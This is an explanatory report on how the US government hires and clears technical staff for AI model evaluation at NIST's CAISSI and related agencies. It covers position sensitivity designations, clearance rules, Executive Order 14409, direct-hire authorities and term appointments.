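# Security clearances and technical hiring for government AI evaluation staff

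## The government's AI evaluators and how federal hiring works

The United States government employs a small number of technical staff to test advanced AI models. These tests, called evaluations, measure a model's abilities, especially those that affect national security, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The main civilian team works at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement science. Other evaluators work for intelligence, energy and cybersecurity agencies.

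To add someone to such a team, a manager needs a legal basis for the appointment and a salary that fits a federal pay system. Ethics officials have to review the recruit's financial ties to AI developers, and investigators have to check the recruit's background. For classified work, the recruit also needs a security clearance, a formal finding that a person may see classified information at a stated level.

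### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Biden's direction. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the change at the time by saying that censorship and regulation had gone on too long "under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Lutnick also shifted the center's mandate more towards national security risks and foreign AI, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank.

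By the end of September 2026, the center had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, and NIST now writes "SI" instead of "AI" on the center's web pages.

The center's core work has changed little. AI companies let it test their models under voluntary agreements, often before release. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) reports that the department signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The center also assesses foreign models, such as those from China's DeepSeek. Its mandate, published on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* home page, is to lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national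 security, and to coordinate with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. This affects staffing because much of the center's own testing needs no access to classified information, while joint work with the intelligence agencies may well need it.

The center formally reports to the director of NIST, but its place in practice is less settled. In October 2026 the news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A month later, when the center had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its model assessments, two former officials described an informal version of the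 same arrangement in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). An informal reporting line does not change the employer, so recruits would still go through NIST's personnel office.

### Teams, money and headcount

The center has offices in Washington and downtown San Francisco. Staff work in person and must be US citizens. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* page lists six teams.

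| Team | Main work |
|---|---|
| Agent Security | Attacks on AI agents, such as hijacking and data poisoning, and guidance on defending against them |
| Applied Systems | Field tests and studies of how AI performs in real workplaces; checks on whether benchmarks measure what they should |
| Chem/Bio | Tests of chemical and biological capabilities, including the design of molecules |
| Cyber | Tests of whether models can find software flaws and write exploits for them |
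| Frontier Assessment | General capability tests of US and foreign models, pre-release testing with AI companies, briefings for officials |
| Partnerships | Agreements with AI companies and universities, guidelines, voluntary standards |

Congress gave the center $10 million for fiscal year 2026, out of $55 million for NIST's AI work, according to a funding letter from members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). The center also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal technology projects. IFP therefore puts the center's actual 2026 budget at about $15 million. Comparisons with Britain's AI Security Institute vary because they use different totals. ABC News counts only the yearly appropriation and puts the American budget at one-eighth of the British one. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July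 2026, puts British funding at almost six times the American level, apparently counting the loan in the American total. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

The center's headcount is harder to establish, because NIST gives none on the center's home page or careers page. The closest official number is in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, which lists 93 positions for all the agency's AI work in fiscal year 2026, equal to 82 people working full time. The center is only part of that work, so it has at most 93 permanent posts. Its budget suggests a lower figure. IFP puts the midpoint cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing. This estimate is rough, because senior researchers cost more, support staff cost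 less and people on loan may cost the center little or nothing, but it suggests a staff in the dozens. Transformer reported in July 2026 that the British institute had more than three times as many.

For fiscal year 2027, NIST has requested another $16 million and 34 positions for AI. IFP treats the $16 million as an expansion of the center, which would bring the center's budget to $27 million. IFP estimates that a minimal version of the center, able to run basic evaluations and little else, would cost $26 million, and that carrying out everything the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan assigns to the center would cost about $84 million a year.

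### Other employers and the skills they compete for

Three other parts of the government need similar people. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence, helps run the classified testing of models' cyber abilities that Executive Order 14409 set up in June 2026 (letter from the Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, shares that task with the NSA and the Treasury. The administration has cut CISA's staff by a third, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The Energy Department's national laboratories have the nuclear and other weapons expertise that some evaluations require. Most of their scientists work for the contractors that run the laboratories, outside the civil-service rules.

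An evaluation team needs an unusual mix of people. NIST's careers page lists software engineers, AI research engineers and scientists, specialists in cybersecurity and biological security, and experienced measurement scientists. Someone has to design tasks that stand in for a real danger, and someone has to build the software around the model, because a model's score can depend heavily on the tools it can use. IFP also stresses that evaluators must read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem, stumbled on the answer by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty. In a biology test, catching all of these errors takes expertise in both biology and software. IFP would add one support employee for every six to ten technical ones.

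### The basic concepts of federal employment

Every federal appointment requires an *appointing authority*, the law or regulation under which an agency may put a particular person in a job. There are many such authorities, and the one an agency uses affects how it may recruit, how long the job can last and what rights the employee has.

Most civilian federal jobs fall into one of two classes. In the *competitive service*, an agency normally advertises the job to the public, rates applicants against set criteria and chooses from among the highest rated. Congress designed this system to stop officials from giving jobs to friends and political allies. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, Mahmood (2026) argues that the competitive-service rules now mostly slow agencies down. The *excepted service* covers jobs outside those procedures,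 and agencies can often recruit a specific candidate for them. The NSA hires its civilians this way. *Direct hire* lets an agency fill a competitive-service job without rating and ranking applicants when candidates are scarce or the need is critical.

The class of a job also affects how secure it is. Most permanent civil servants can appeal against dismissal after an initial trial period, but that protection has narrowed. AIP's *The Week of June 8, 2026* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the White House moved about 8,000 employees into Schedule Policy/Career, a category in which agencies can dismiss them far more easily. A candidate leaving a secure job in industry may reasonably ask which category the new job is in.

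The *General Schedule* is the main federal pay scale for white-collar jobs. It has 15 grades, each with ten steps. Salaries vary by region up to a legal ceiling, which Mahmood gives as $195,200 for 2025. NIST groups the grades into its own broader pay bands.

A *suitability check* and a security clearance are separate decisions, though newcomers often confuse them. A suitability check concerns whether a person's character and conduct make them fit for federal employment, and officials look at things like criminal conduct or lies on the application. Everyone who joins the civil service goes through some version of it, although for excepted-service jobs it is usually called "fitness". A clearance concerns whether the government can trust a person with classified information, and only people whose work requires access to it need one. For a clearance, officials also weigh matters that have little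 to do with conduct, such as close relatives abroad. One background investigation can serve both decisions, but the results can differ. An engineer with a spotless record and a brother in a foreign ministry might pass the suitability check easily and wait a long time for a clearance. People can't apply for a clearance themselves because an agency, or a contractor working for one, has to sponsor them.

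### One hire, step by step

Suppose the center wants to recruit an engineer from an AI company to build tests of hacking ability. The hire runs through six steps.

1. *Define the job.* The manager and the personnel office write down the duties, assign the job to a federal occupation and grade, and decide how sensitive it is. The results can look odd from outside. NIST advertised one post at the center as "AI Research Scientist (IT Specialist)", the second title being the federal occupation. The sensitivity level determines how deep the background investigation will go.

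2. *Choose an authority.* The personnel office decides whether to use open competition, direct hire, an excepted appointment or a loan from another employer. If it advertises the job, the engineer has to apply by the rules of the notice. For the research scientist post that meant applying through USAJOBS, the government's recruitment site, with a résumé of at most two pages. Reviewers would ignore anything beyond the second page. The center also had a form for general expressions of interest, and a strong candidate who filled in only that form had not applied.

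3. *Set pay.* The personnel office places the engineer on the pay scale. A starting salary above the usual entry point, or a recruitment bonus, needs approval before the first day of work.

4. *Screen for conflicts.* Ethics officials compare the engineer's investments and other ties with the duties of the job. Shares in a former employer are the obvious difficulty, since the center tests that company's models. The engineer may have to sell them or stay out of the work they affect.

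5. *Clear.* The engineer fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, finances and foreign contacts. Investigators check the answers, usually from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most federal background investigations. Officials then decide on suitability and, if the job requires it, on the clearance.

6. *Start.* The personnel office turns its tentative offer into a final one and agrees on a date.

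The agency must complete the first two steps before the others, because it cannot advertise a job it has not defined or order an investigation without knowing how deep it should go. The next three steps can happen at the same time. Once the engineer has accepted a tentative offer, the personnel office can seek approval for the salary while ethics officials review the engineer's shareholdings and investigators start on the questionnaire. Doing these steps one after another makes hiring take longer for no benefit.

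Even earlier, at the interview, a manager can warn candidates that they may have to sell shares. Candidates can also start collecting old addresses and the names of foreign contacts before anyone asks for them. The ethics review should also start early because it can send the hiring process back to the first step. For example, if the engineer would have to stay out of all work on a major developer's models, the job as written may no longer make sense.

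If the job's sensitivity level allows it, the engineer can start work before the clearance comes through. The engineer begins with unclassified evaluations, the kind the center itself leads, and takes up classified work once cleared.

### Hiring status in late 2026

The center is not currently recruiting for any of its teams, according to notices in each of the six entries on its careers page, which NIST updated on September 30, 2026. As recently as March, the center was inviting AI experts to come forward as it expanded its work, according to Smith (2026) in *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. No newer vacancy had appeared by early December.

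The page still lists one other way in, through the Applied Systems team's participation in the NRC Research Associateship Program, a fellowship run by the National Academies with application rounds in February and August. The center is also still producing technical guidance, and NIST is taking public comments until February 22, 2027 on its draft advice for measuring "uplift", meaning how much an AI system improves what a person can do. The 34 extra positions in the 2027 budget request depend on Congress. While it waits, NIST can write the job descriptions and settle the positions' sensitivity levels, since neither task requires a candidate.

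## Deciding which jobs need a clearance and who can hold one

An agency decides whether a job needs a clearance when it defines the job and sets its sensitivity level. That decision affects how soon a recruit can start, and it can rule out many of the people a manager hoped to hire.

### How an agency designates a job

At the Commerce Department, the hiring manager evaluates the job with the Position Designation Automated Tool, according to the department's *Position Sensitivity* page. The manager enters the job's duties, and the tool rates the job for risk and, where it applies, sensitivity. *Risk* is the harm the person in the job could do to the public's trust in the government and to the agency's work, while *sensitivity* is the harm they could do to national security.

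Jobs with moderate or high risk but no national security sensitivity are *public trust* positions. The people in them go through a background investigation but get no access to classified information. The federal regulation *Designation of National Security Positions* (eCFR, 2015) divides sensitive jobs into three levels. The prices below are what agencies outside the Defense Department have paid per investigation since October 1, 2026, according to *Public Trust Positions*, a guide on the recruitment site ClearedJobs.net.

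| Designation | Possible damage to national security | Classified access | Old tier | New tier | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk public trust | None specified | None | 2 | Moderate | $455 |
| High-risk public trust | None specified | None | 4 | High | $4,460 |
| Noncritical-sensitive | Significant or serious | Confidential, Secret, L | 3 | Moderate | $455 |
| Critical-sensitive | Exceptionally grave | Top Secret, Q | 5 | High | $5,890 |
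| Special-sensitive | Inestimable | SCI | 5 | High | $5,890 |

Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence material that requires an approval in addition to a clearance. Job notices usually list a top secret clearance with SCI access as "TS/SCI". Q and L are the Energy Department's own clearance categories. *Personnel Vetting Basics*, a government fact sheet, links them to the development, production and use of nuclear weapons. An evaluator who works with a national laboratory to test whether a model reveals weapons designs would probably need a Q clearance.

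The table has two columns of tiers because the government is replacing five kinds of investigation with three. The Interior Business Center's *Three Tier Investigative Model* matches the old tiers to the new ones. In April 2026, the FBI became the first agency approved to offer the new investigations, and all the others should follow by the end of September 2027, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). A manager hiring in late 2026 may therefore see either set of names. Under the new model, a high-risk public trust job and a Top Secret job require the same tier of investigation, so moving an employee from the first to the second should become easier.

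A job can be sensitive even if it involves no classified information. The regulation's examples of critical-sensitive jobs include those with unlimited access to proprietary information whose disclosure could do exceptionally grave damage. If a developer gave the government a copy of a powerful unreleased model, the engineer who looked after it might hold a critical-sensitive job. The engineer would go through the same investigation as someone with a Top Secret clearance but would not get a clearance.

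In a March 2026 memo to agencies, *Streamlining Vetting Processes in Support of the Merit Hiring Plan*, Knouff (2026) of the Office of Personnel Management warned that giving a job too low a designation exposes the agency to risk, and that too high a designation wastes investigators' time and the agency's money.

Too high a designation can also delay the start date. Investigators must normally finish before someone starts a sensitive job. In an emergency, the head of an agency can waive this rule for noncritical-sensitive and critical-sensitive jobs, but not for special-sensitive ones. SCI access makes a job special-sensitive, so a manager who asks for it just in case rules out a waiver. If the first year's work is unclassified, the manager can designate the job at a lower level and raise it when the duties change. The agency then has 14 working days to start the deeper investigation, and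 it decides whether the employee can do the sensitive work in the meantime.

### Which evaluation tasks need classified access

Two of four CAISI job notices list no clearance requirement. One sought engineers and scientists for the Agent Security team to build benchmarks, attack AI agents to find their weaknesses, and write security guidance. The other sought someone to test specialized biological models, such as tools for designing molecules, and analyze what the results mean for biosecurity.

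The other two notices required applicants to hold a current TS/SCI clearance. One was for an expert in offensive hacking who could make CAISI's tests reflect the methods of real adversaries and brief senior officials on the results. The other was for a biologist to lead tests of language models' chemical and biological abilities, and it listed the clearance as SCI. CAISI explained in both notices that the duties "require immediate access to classified intelligence".

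One of the two biology jobs needed a clearance and the other did not, so a job's subject alone does not determine whether it needs one. The information an evaluator needs to interpret a result matters more. Suppose a model writes a program that breaks into a common type of router. An engineer can use public tools and a router bought in a shop to confirm that the program works. Whether it would help a particular foreign intelligence service depends on what that service can already do, and the best evidence on that is often classified. In biology, an evaluator can check a model's laboratory advice against published research, but may need intelligence to judge whether the advice would remove an obstacle that a known weapons program has faced.

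Running public benchmarks is the most obvious example of work that needs no clearance, because anyone with access to the models could do it. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that CAISI combined the results of nine widely used public benchmarks when it compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro with other models.

Evaluators who test unreleased models need a clearance only if the test uses classified material or officials classify the findings. An unreleased model is the company's secret, and a nondisclosure agreement can protect it. The Miami Herald reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models not yet available to the public. Some of these tests bring cleared and uncleared staff together. CAISI oversees a testing group called TRAINS, which also draws on the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of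 Health.

CAISI avoided a long wait by requiring a current clearance, but this limited its choice to people who already had one, mostly from the military, the intelligence agencies and their contractors. A skilled hacker at an AI company who had never held a clearance did not qualify. Former contractors may not have qualified either, because they generally need a new clearance after more than 24 months without access to classified information, according to the LawAI report *Building AI Surge Capacity*. A manager who can wait could instead ask for applicants who are able to obtain a clearance.

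### What Executive Order 14409 moved into classified channels

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up two things.

- *A classified benchmarking process.* The agencies measure how well AI models can hack, and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models meet it.
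- *A voluntary framework for early access.* Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

Trump also ruled out using these provisions to require a license or approval for new models. The provisions cover only hacking, so they do not move biological or chemical testing into classified channels.

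The order requires the three lead agencies to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, when they design the process. But it does not name Commerce or NIST among the offices the NSA's director is to consult on which models are covered. Staff at the center need clearances to work on the benchmark, but not to continue their own unclassified cyber tests.

The unclassified work has also become less public. In June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish again. In the letter, released in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd,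 2026), he argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's published work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models helps businesses avoid unsafe products. A job that requires no clearance no longer guarantees that recruits will be able to publish.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the new system has developed. In August 2026 the White House introduced a framework built "behind closed doors", according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Later that month the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Kosiba did not say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model. By then the White House had told developers that the program would exclude open-weight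 models, which anyone can download and modify.

In the latest account, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported in December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. The administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", according to VandeHei, who does not name them. If so, the arrangement is less voluntary in practice than on paper. VandeHei also calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack-test the best models. That seems too strong, since CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations, but it does suggest that an evaluator without a clearance may miss some of the most important work. CAISI does still receive some sensitive news. In 2026, at least three AI companies told both CAISI and the NSA about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break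 encryption.

There are good reasons to keep a hacking benchmark secret. Developers could train their models on published questions, which would make the scores meaningless, and the questions might reveal which weaknesses worry the government. But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessments and may never learn the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch errors. Cleared staff at the center could do some of that checking if the NSA let them see the benchmark. Funding for such staff is uncertain because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order relies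 on existing budgets and leaves unclear what resources the benchmarking will have.

### Citizenship

Only US citizens, including naturalized citizens, can hold a security clearance. This rule excludes many strong candidates because, according to LawAI, non-citizens make up a significant portion of the AI talent studying or working in the United States. LawAI gives no percentage, and figures for foreign-born researchers would overstate the loss because many of them have become citizens.

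The government can give a non-citizen a *limited access authorization*. Under Executive Order 12968, the 1995 order on access to classified information, the person must have special expertise that the agency has a compelling reason to use. Access covers only a specific program or project and cannot exceed what the United States could share with the person's own country. Investigators must also be able to check the previous ten years of the person's life. These authorizations do not go above Secret, so a non-citizen could not have used one to qualify for either of the CAISI jobs that required TS/SCI.

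All staff at the center must be citizens, so removing the clearance requirement from a job does not open it to non-citizens. They can still contribute from outside, for example by publishing benchmarks that the center uses.

### Drug use and foreign ties

For citizens, officials apply the national adjudicative guidelines, which the Director of National Intelligence issued as Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4). The 13 guidelines cover matters such as debt, criminal conduct, drug use and foreign influence. Most problems do not disqualify a candidate automatically. Officials weigh each one against mitigating facts, such as how long ago it happened, and then judge the person as a whole. Candidates should answer the questionnaire fully, because lying about a minor matter can do more damage than the matter itself.

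*Past drug use* probably discourages many technical candidates. Most states now allow marijuana in at least some circumstances, but officials judge drug use by federal standards. Under SEAD 4, an old and isolated episode counts for much less than recent or regular use. But agencies apply the guideline differently. Experts told LawAI that some agencies tolerate almost no past use, while others may discount use from several years ago. Some agencies may also excuse past use by a person they badly need, but LawAI found no consistent standards for this. A candidate rejected by one agency might therefore succeed at another. Drug use can matter even for candidates who avoid classified work, because all four CAISI notices require a drug test.

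*Foreign contacts* are common in AI research because people study abroad and write papers with colleagues in other countries. Officials ask whether a relationship could make someone vulnerable to pressure or divide their loyalties. They look at how close it is, which country is involved and whether that country tries to obtain American secrets. A former co-author in Canada should rarely matter. A candidate who calls their parents in China every week is likely to face many more questions, even if neither the candidate nor the parents have done anything wrong.

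*Foreign property* raises a similar concern, since a foreign government could threaten to seize it. Officials consider how much the property is worth and how much the owner depends on it. A small share of a grandparent's house raises less concern than an apartment that makes up most of a candidate's wealth. The same guideline covers foreign bank accounts and business interests, including a stake in a foreign start-up.

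A manager should explain the rules to every finalist in the same way and refer detailed questions to the security office, rather than try to predict the clearance outcome or reject candidates because of their family background.

### Clearing everyone or splitting the team

A team that does both kinds of work can clear everyone, or clear some people and keep the rest on unclassified work.

The investigation fee should not decide which jobs require a clearance. The center's 2026 budget could pay for about 43 people. Top Secret investigations for all of them, at $5,890 each, would cost about $253,000, which is less than IFP's estimate of the yearly cost of one technical employee. For someone who would need a high-risk public trust investigation anyway, the extra cost is only $1,430. The team would also need secure rooms and computers for SCI, but it would need those even if only a few people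 were cleared.

The main drawbacks of requiring a clearance are delay and lost candidates. A Top Secret clearance with SCI access generally takes at least six months, and often closer to a year or more, according to LawAI. Some candidates will take another job while they wait, and others will not apply because they have used drugs or do not want investigators to interview their friends and neighbors. If the center required a clearance for every job, it would lose these people even from teams that rarely handle classified information.

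LawAI still sees value in clearing people before a definite need arises, because nobody can predict what information a future crisis will involve. This conflicts with the Office of Personnel Management's warning against over-designation. LawAI's argument is strongest for people the government would call on in an emergency, such as a senior hacking expert, and much weaker for someone who studies how office workers use AI.

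Splitting the team into cleared and uncleared staff means that some people cannot read findings that bear on their own work. For example, an uncleared engineer might build a hacking test, and a cleared colleague might then learn from an intelligence report that real attackers use another method. The colleague can ask for a change to the test but cannot explain why, so the engineer may fix the wrong thing.

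The problem is worse when a classified test goes wrong. Evaluators check whether a score is real by reading the records of the model's work, and those records will probably be classified too. If only managers and policy specialists are cleared, nobody allowed to read the records will be able to debug the code. Clearing the whole team would reduce this problem but not eliminate it, because people with clearances may see only the information their work requires.

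The center's mandate is unclassified evaluation, so clearing some of its staff makes more sense than clearing everyone. The NSA needs cleared staff throughout because its contribution is classified. The center could clear the leads of its cyber and chemical-biological teams and at least two engineers on each team who can run and repair a test themselves. If a team had only one cleared engineer and that person resigned, the team might be unable to check its own classified results until someone else was cleared.

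## Direct hire and term appointments

After a manager has defined a job and set its sensitivity level, the personnel office chooses an appointing authority. CAISI's 2026 notices combined *direct hire*, which makes it easier to select someone, with a *term appointment*, which limits how long that person can stay. An agency can use either without the other, such as by filling a permanent job through direct hire.

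### The two legal tests

Congress created the main form of direct hire in the Homeland Security Act of 2002, according to *Direct Hire Authority Under 5 USC § 3304*, a research brief from the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals. The law is section 3304 of title 5 of the US Code, and the detailed rules are in part 337 of title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The authority covers competitive-service jobs up to GS-15, but not senior executive or excepted-service jobs.

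The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, normally has to find that the jobs meet one of two tests.

- *A severe shortage of candidates.* The agency has trouble finding people with the necessary skills despite extensive recruitment, longer application periods and, where they apply, incentives such as special salary rates. This definition comes from the regulation, which FindLaw reproduces.
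- *A critical hiring need.* A new law, a presidential directive, an emergency or a similar event forces the agency to fill jobs urgently, and its other appointing authorities are impractical or ineffective.

An agency that wants its own direct hire authority has to document a shortage of candidates or a critical need. OPM's *Direct Hire Authority* page lists the evidence that can show a shortage, such as counts of vacancies, qualified applicants and declined offers. The agency needs evidence for every occupation, grade and location it wants to cover, usually from the past year. Clearance requirements can also help show a shortage, so an agency could report how many skilled hackers it turned away because they had no clearance. To show a critical need, the agency describes the event that created the need and says how long the need will last. The Treasury, for example, could cite Executive Order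 14409 and its 60-day deadline.

Only a senior official can send OPM such a request. Most managers of evaluation teams will never need one, because existing authorities cover the jobs they want to fill.

### From public notice to offer

Direct hire doesn't let a manager simply appoint a favorite engineer. At NIST, the process has five steps.

1. *Public notice.* The personnel office posts the job on USAJOBS. The manager can encourage the engineer to apply, but cannot skip the notice.

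2. *Qualification check.* The personnel office checks that applicants are eligible and meet the minimum requirements. Subject experts often review the résumés as well.

3. *Priority for displaced employees.* Federal employees who are losing their jobs in a reorganization can get priority if they are well qualified. CAISI's notices defined this as a score of at least 85.

4. *Selection.* The personnel office refers every applicant who meets the minimum requirements. The hiring official can interview all, some or none of them, as NIST's *After you Apply* explains.

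5. *Offer.* The personnel office makes a tentative offer, and a final one once the candidate has met conditions such as the background investigation.

Direct hire skips both the ranking of applicants and veterans' preference, which gives eligible veterans an advantage over other candidates. The rules on citizenship, qualifications, suitability and hiring relatives still apply. The one-year probationary period also applies, although earlier federal service can count towards it.

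Direct hire gives the hiring official more freedom to choose, but the candidates are not ranked. If 300 people apply and 120 meet the minimum requirements, the official receives 120 names in no particular order, and someone still has to work out which of them can do the job well.

### NIST's authority and the government-wide ones

NIST has its own direct-hire authority, which is older than the center and does not depend on any AI policy. The authority is part of the separate personnel system that NIST has run since 1987. After a pilot that began in 2011, NIST's *Alternative Personnel Management System (APMS)* (2012) notice made direct hire permanent for most scientific and engineering jobs at pay band III and above. The notice left out information technology jobs and two general engineering and science occupations, but NIST added all three in April 2019 (Federal Register, 2019). Without that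 change, the authority would not cover several of the center's evaluation jobs, which NIST classifies as information technology.

OPM has also issued authorities that agencies across the government can use. The AI authority, GW-009, dates from December 29, 2023. The table compares it with NIST's own authority and two other government-wide ones that could help an evaluation team. The numbers in the table are *occupational series*, the codes the government uses to classify jobs.

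| Authority | Relevant jobs | Level | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's own | All scientific and engineering jobs | Pay band III and above | No fixed date |
| Artificial intelligence (GW-009) | IT specialist (2210), computer scientist (1550), computer engineer (0854), management and program analyst (0343) | GS-9 to GS-15 | December 31, 2028 |
| Science and technology (GW-007) | Biological science (0401), mathematics (1520), statistics (1529 and 1530), data science (1560) | GS-11 to GS-15 | December 31, 2028 |
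| Cybersecurity (GW-008) | IT cybersecurity specialist (2210), computer scientist (1550), computer engineer (0854) | GS-12 to GS-15 | December 31, 2028 |

The AI direct-hire authority does not cover biologists, so an agency without its own authority would have to hire a biosecurity evaluator under the science and technology authority. The AI authority covers analysts only if their work involves designing and developing machine-learning systems, which would probably exclude someone who only writes policy.

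CAISI's notices appear to rely on NIST's own direct hire authority, because they describe "occupations for which NIST has a severe shortage of candidates", while OPM based the AI authority on a critical hiring need.

OPM issued the AI hiring authority in support of Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the authority did not automatically end with it because its legal basis is the 2002 law and OPM's regulations. *Human Resources Flexibilities for Recruiting and Retaining Information Technology, Cyber, Artificial Intelligence* (Hinton, 2025), an OPM memo issued in December 2025, reminded agencies that they could still use direct hire for AI jobs. OPM's website still lists the authority. OPM can end it before 2028, which would matter little to NIST but much more to an agency with no such authority of its own.

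An agency normally needs only to send the candidate a written job offer by the final date, and it can finish the background investigation afterwards. An engineer who received an offer in mid-December 2028 could therefore start work in the spring of 2029.

For information technology jobs, OPM's *Examining System* (2019) rule also lets the heads of certain agencies decide for themselves whether they face a shortage.

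### A CAISI notice in detail

In February 2026, CAISI advertised for a computer scientist to write guidelines on AI evaluation, security and agents. The recruitment site FreshGovJobs reposted the notice as *AI Standards Architect* (2026).

- *Series and pay band.* The code was ZP-1550-III/IV. "ZP" is NIST's scientific and engineering career path, 1550 is the computer science series, and the job was open at band III or band IV.
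- *Basic requirement.* Applicants needed a bachelor's degree in computer science, or another bachelor's degree with 30 semester hours of mathematics, statistics and computer science. At least 15 of those hours had to be in mathematics and statistics, including calculus.
- *Specialized experience.* Band III required a year of work at a level equal to GS-9, including technical evaluations of or research on AI models. Band IV required a year at a level equal to GS-12, and applicants had to have planned evaluations and led projects.
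- *Degree substitutes.* For band III, a doctorate or three years of study towards one could replace the year of experience. The notice offered no such substitute for band IV.
- *Résumé.* The center's usual two-page limit applied.
- *Closing date.* The notice opened on February 3 and closed on February 23.

A new machine learning PhD who had never held a job could therefore qualify for band III but not band IV. Applicants should read the original notice because reposts can be misleading. FreshGovJobs, for example, labeled the job GS-9, but that was the level of experience required for band III, not the level of the job.

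The choice of series greatly affects who can apply. NIST advertised the Agent Security jobs in the 2210 series, which has no degree requirement. Applicants needed a year of experience in one of three areas: building software that evaluates, trains or deploys AI; research in deep learning or adversarial machine learning; or work on cybersecurity threats. A self-taught engineer could qualify, but NIST did not let applicants qualify through education, so a new PhD would have had to present their research as experience. The same was true of the job NIST advertised on the Frontier Assessment team.

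CAISI put its job for an offensive hacking expert in the 1550 series, which requires a degree. A self-taught hacker without the right degree could not have qualified, even with years of experience and a current TS/SCI clearance. Many good hackers learned outside universities, and the clearance requirement had already made the pool small. If the duties also fit a series with no degree requirement, a manager should choose the series that keeps the best candidates eligible.

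The 2210 notices required applicants to show experience of attention to detail, customer service, oral communication and problem solving, as well as technical work. An AI researcher might leave customer service off a two-page résumé, but the notice defined it broadly enough to include helping colleagues or other organizations that use one's work. A researcher who had supported outside users of a testing tool could mention that.

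Reviewers at NIST also cannot infer skills from a job title such as "research engineer", even at a famous AI company. A better entry would say that the applicant built software to test models on 200 hacking tasks, and give the months worked and the hours per week. A manager can explain this at recruiting events before a notice opens. Applicants can't correct their résumés after it closes.

### How term appointments work

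CAISI could extend the appointments in these notices "up to four years without further competition". That is the usual limit for a term appointment, a competitive-service job that lasts more than one year but is not permanent. Under the rules in eCFR's *Temporary and Term Employment*, an agency can use a term appointment for a project, for an unusually heavy workload or when its future funding is uncertain. It can appoint someone for two years, for example, and then extend the appointment in stages.

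Since December 2022, agencies have been able to offer terms of up to ten years in many scientific and technical occupations. These include the 1550 and 2210 series, so NIST could have advertised its evaluation jobs with the longer limit. It can't now extend its four-year appointments to ten years, because the job notice must mention the ten-year option from the start. The Interior Department's *Ten Year Term Appointing Authority for STEM Positions* requires a new appointment for such a change. OPM can approve an extension beyond four years, but the agency has to justify it.

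*Benefits* for full-time term employees generally include the same health insurance, leave and retirement plan that permanent staff get. Non-permanent employees gained access to the regular health program only in 2015, according to Government Executive's *The Biden Administration Will Allow Agencies to Appoint Some Employees Into 10-Year* (2022). But a single four-year term is too short to qualify for the federal pension, which requires five years of service.

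*Protection against dismissal* is weak in the first year, which is a probationary period for every term employee without enough earlier federal service. CAISI warned in its notices that employment could end after that year unless the employee received written certification that keeping them "advances the public interest", so the supervisor has to act to keep a good employee. If a recruit spends nine months waiting for a clearance, the supervisor will have seen only three months of classified work before the decision. In December 2025, OPM proposed to hear appeals from dismissed probationers itself, instead of leaving them to the Merit Systems Protection Board. Term employees who pass probation can generally appeal against dismissal, but not against the expiry of their term.

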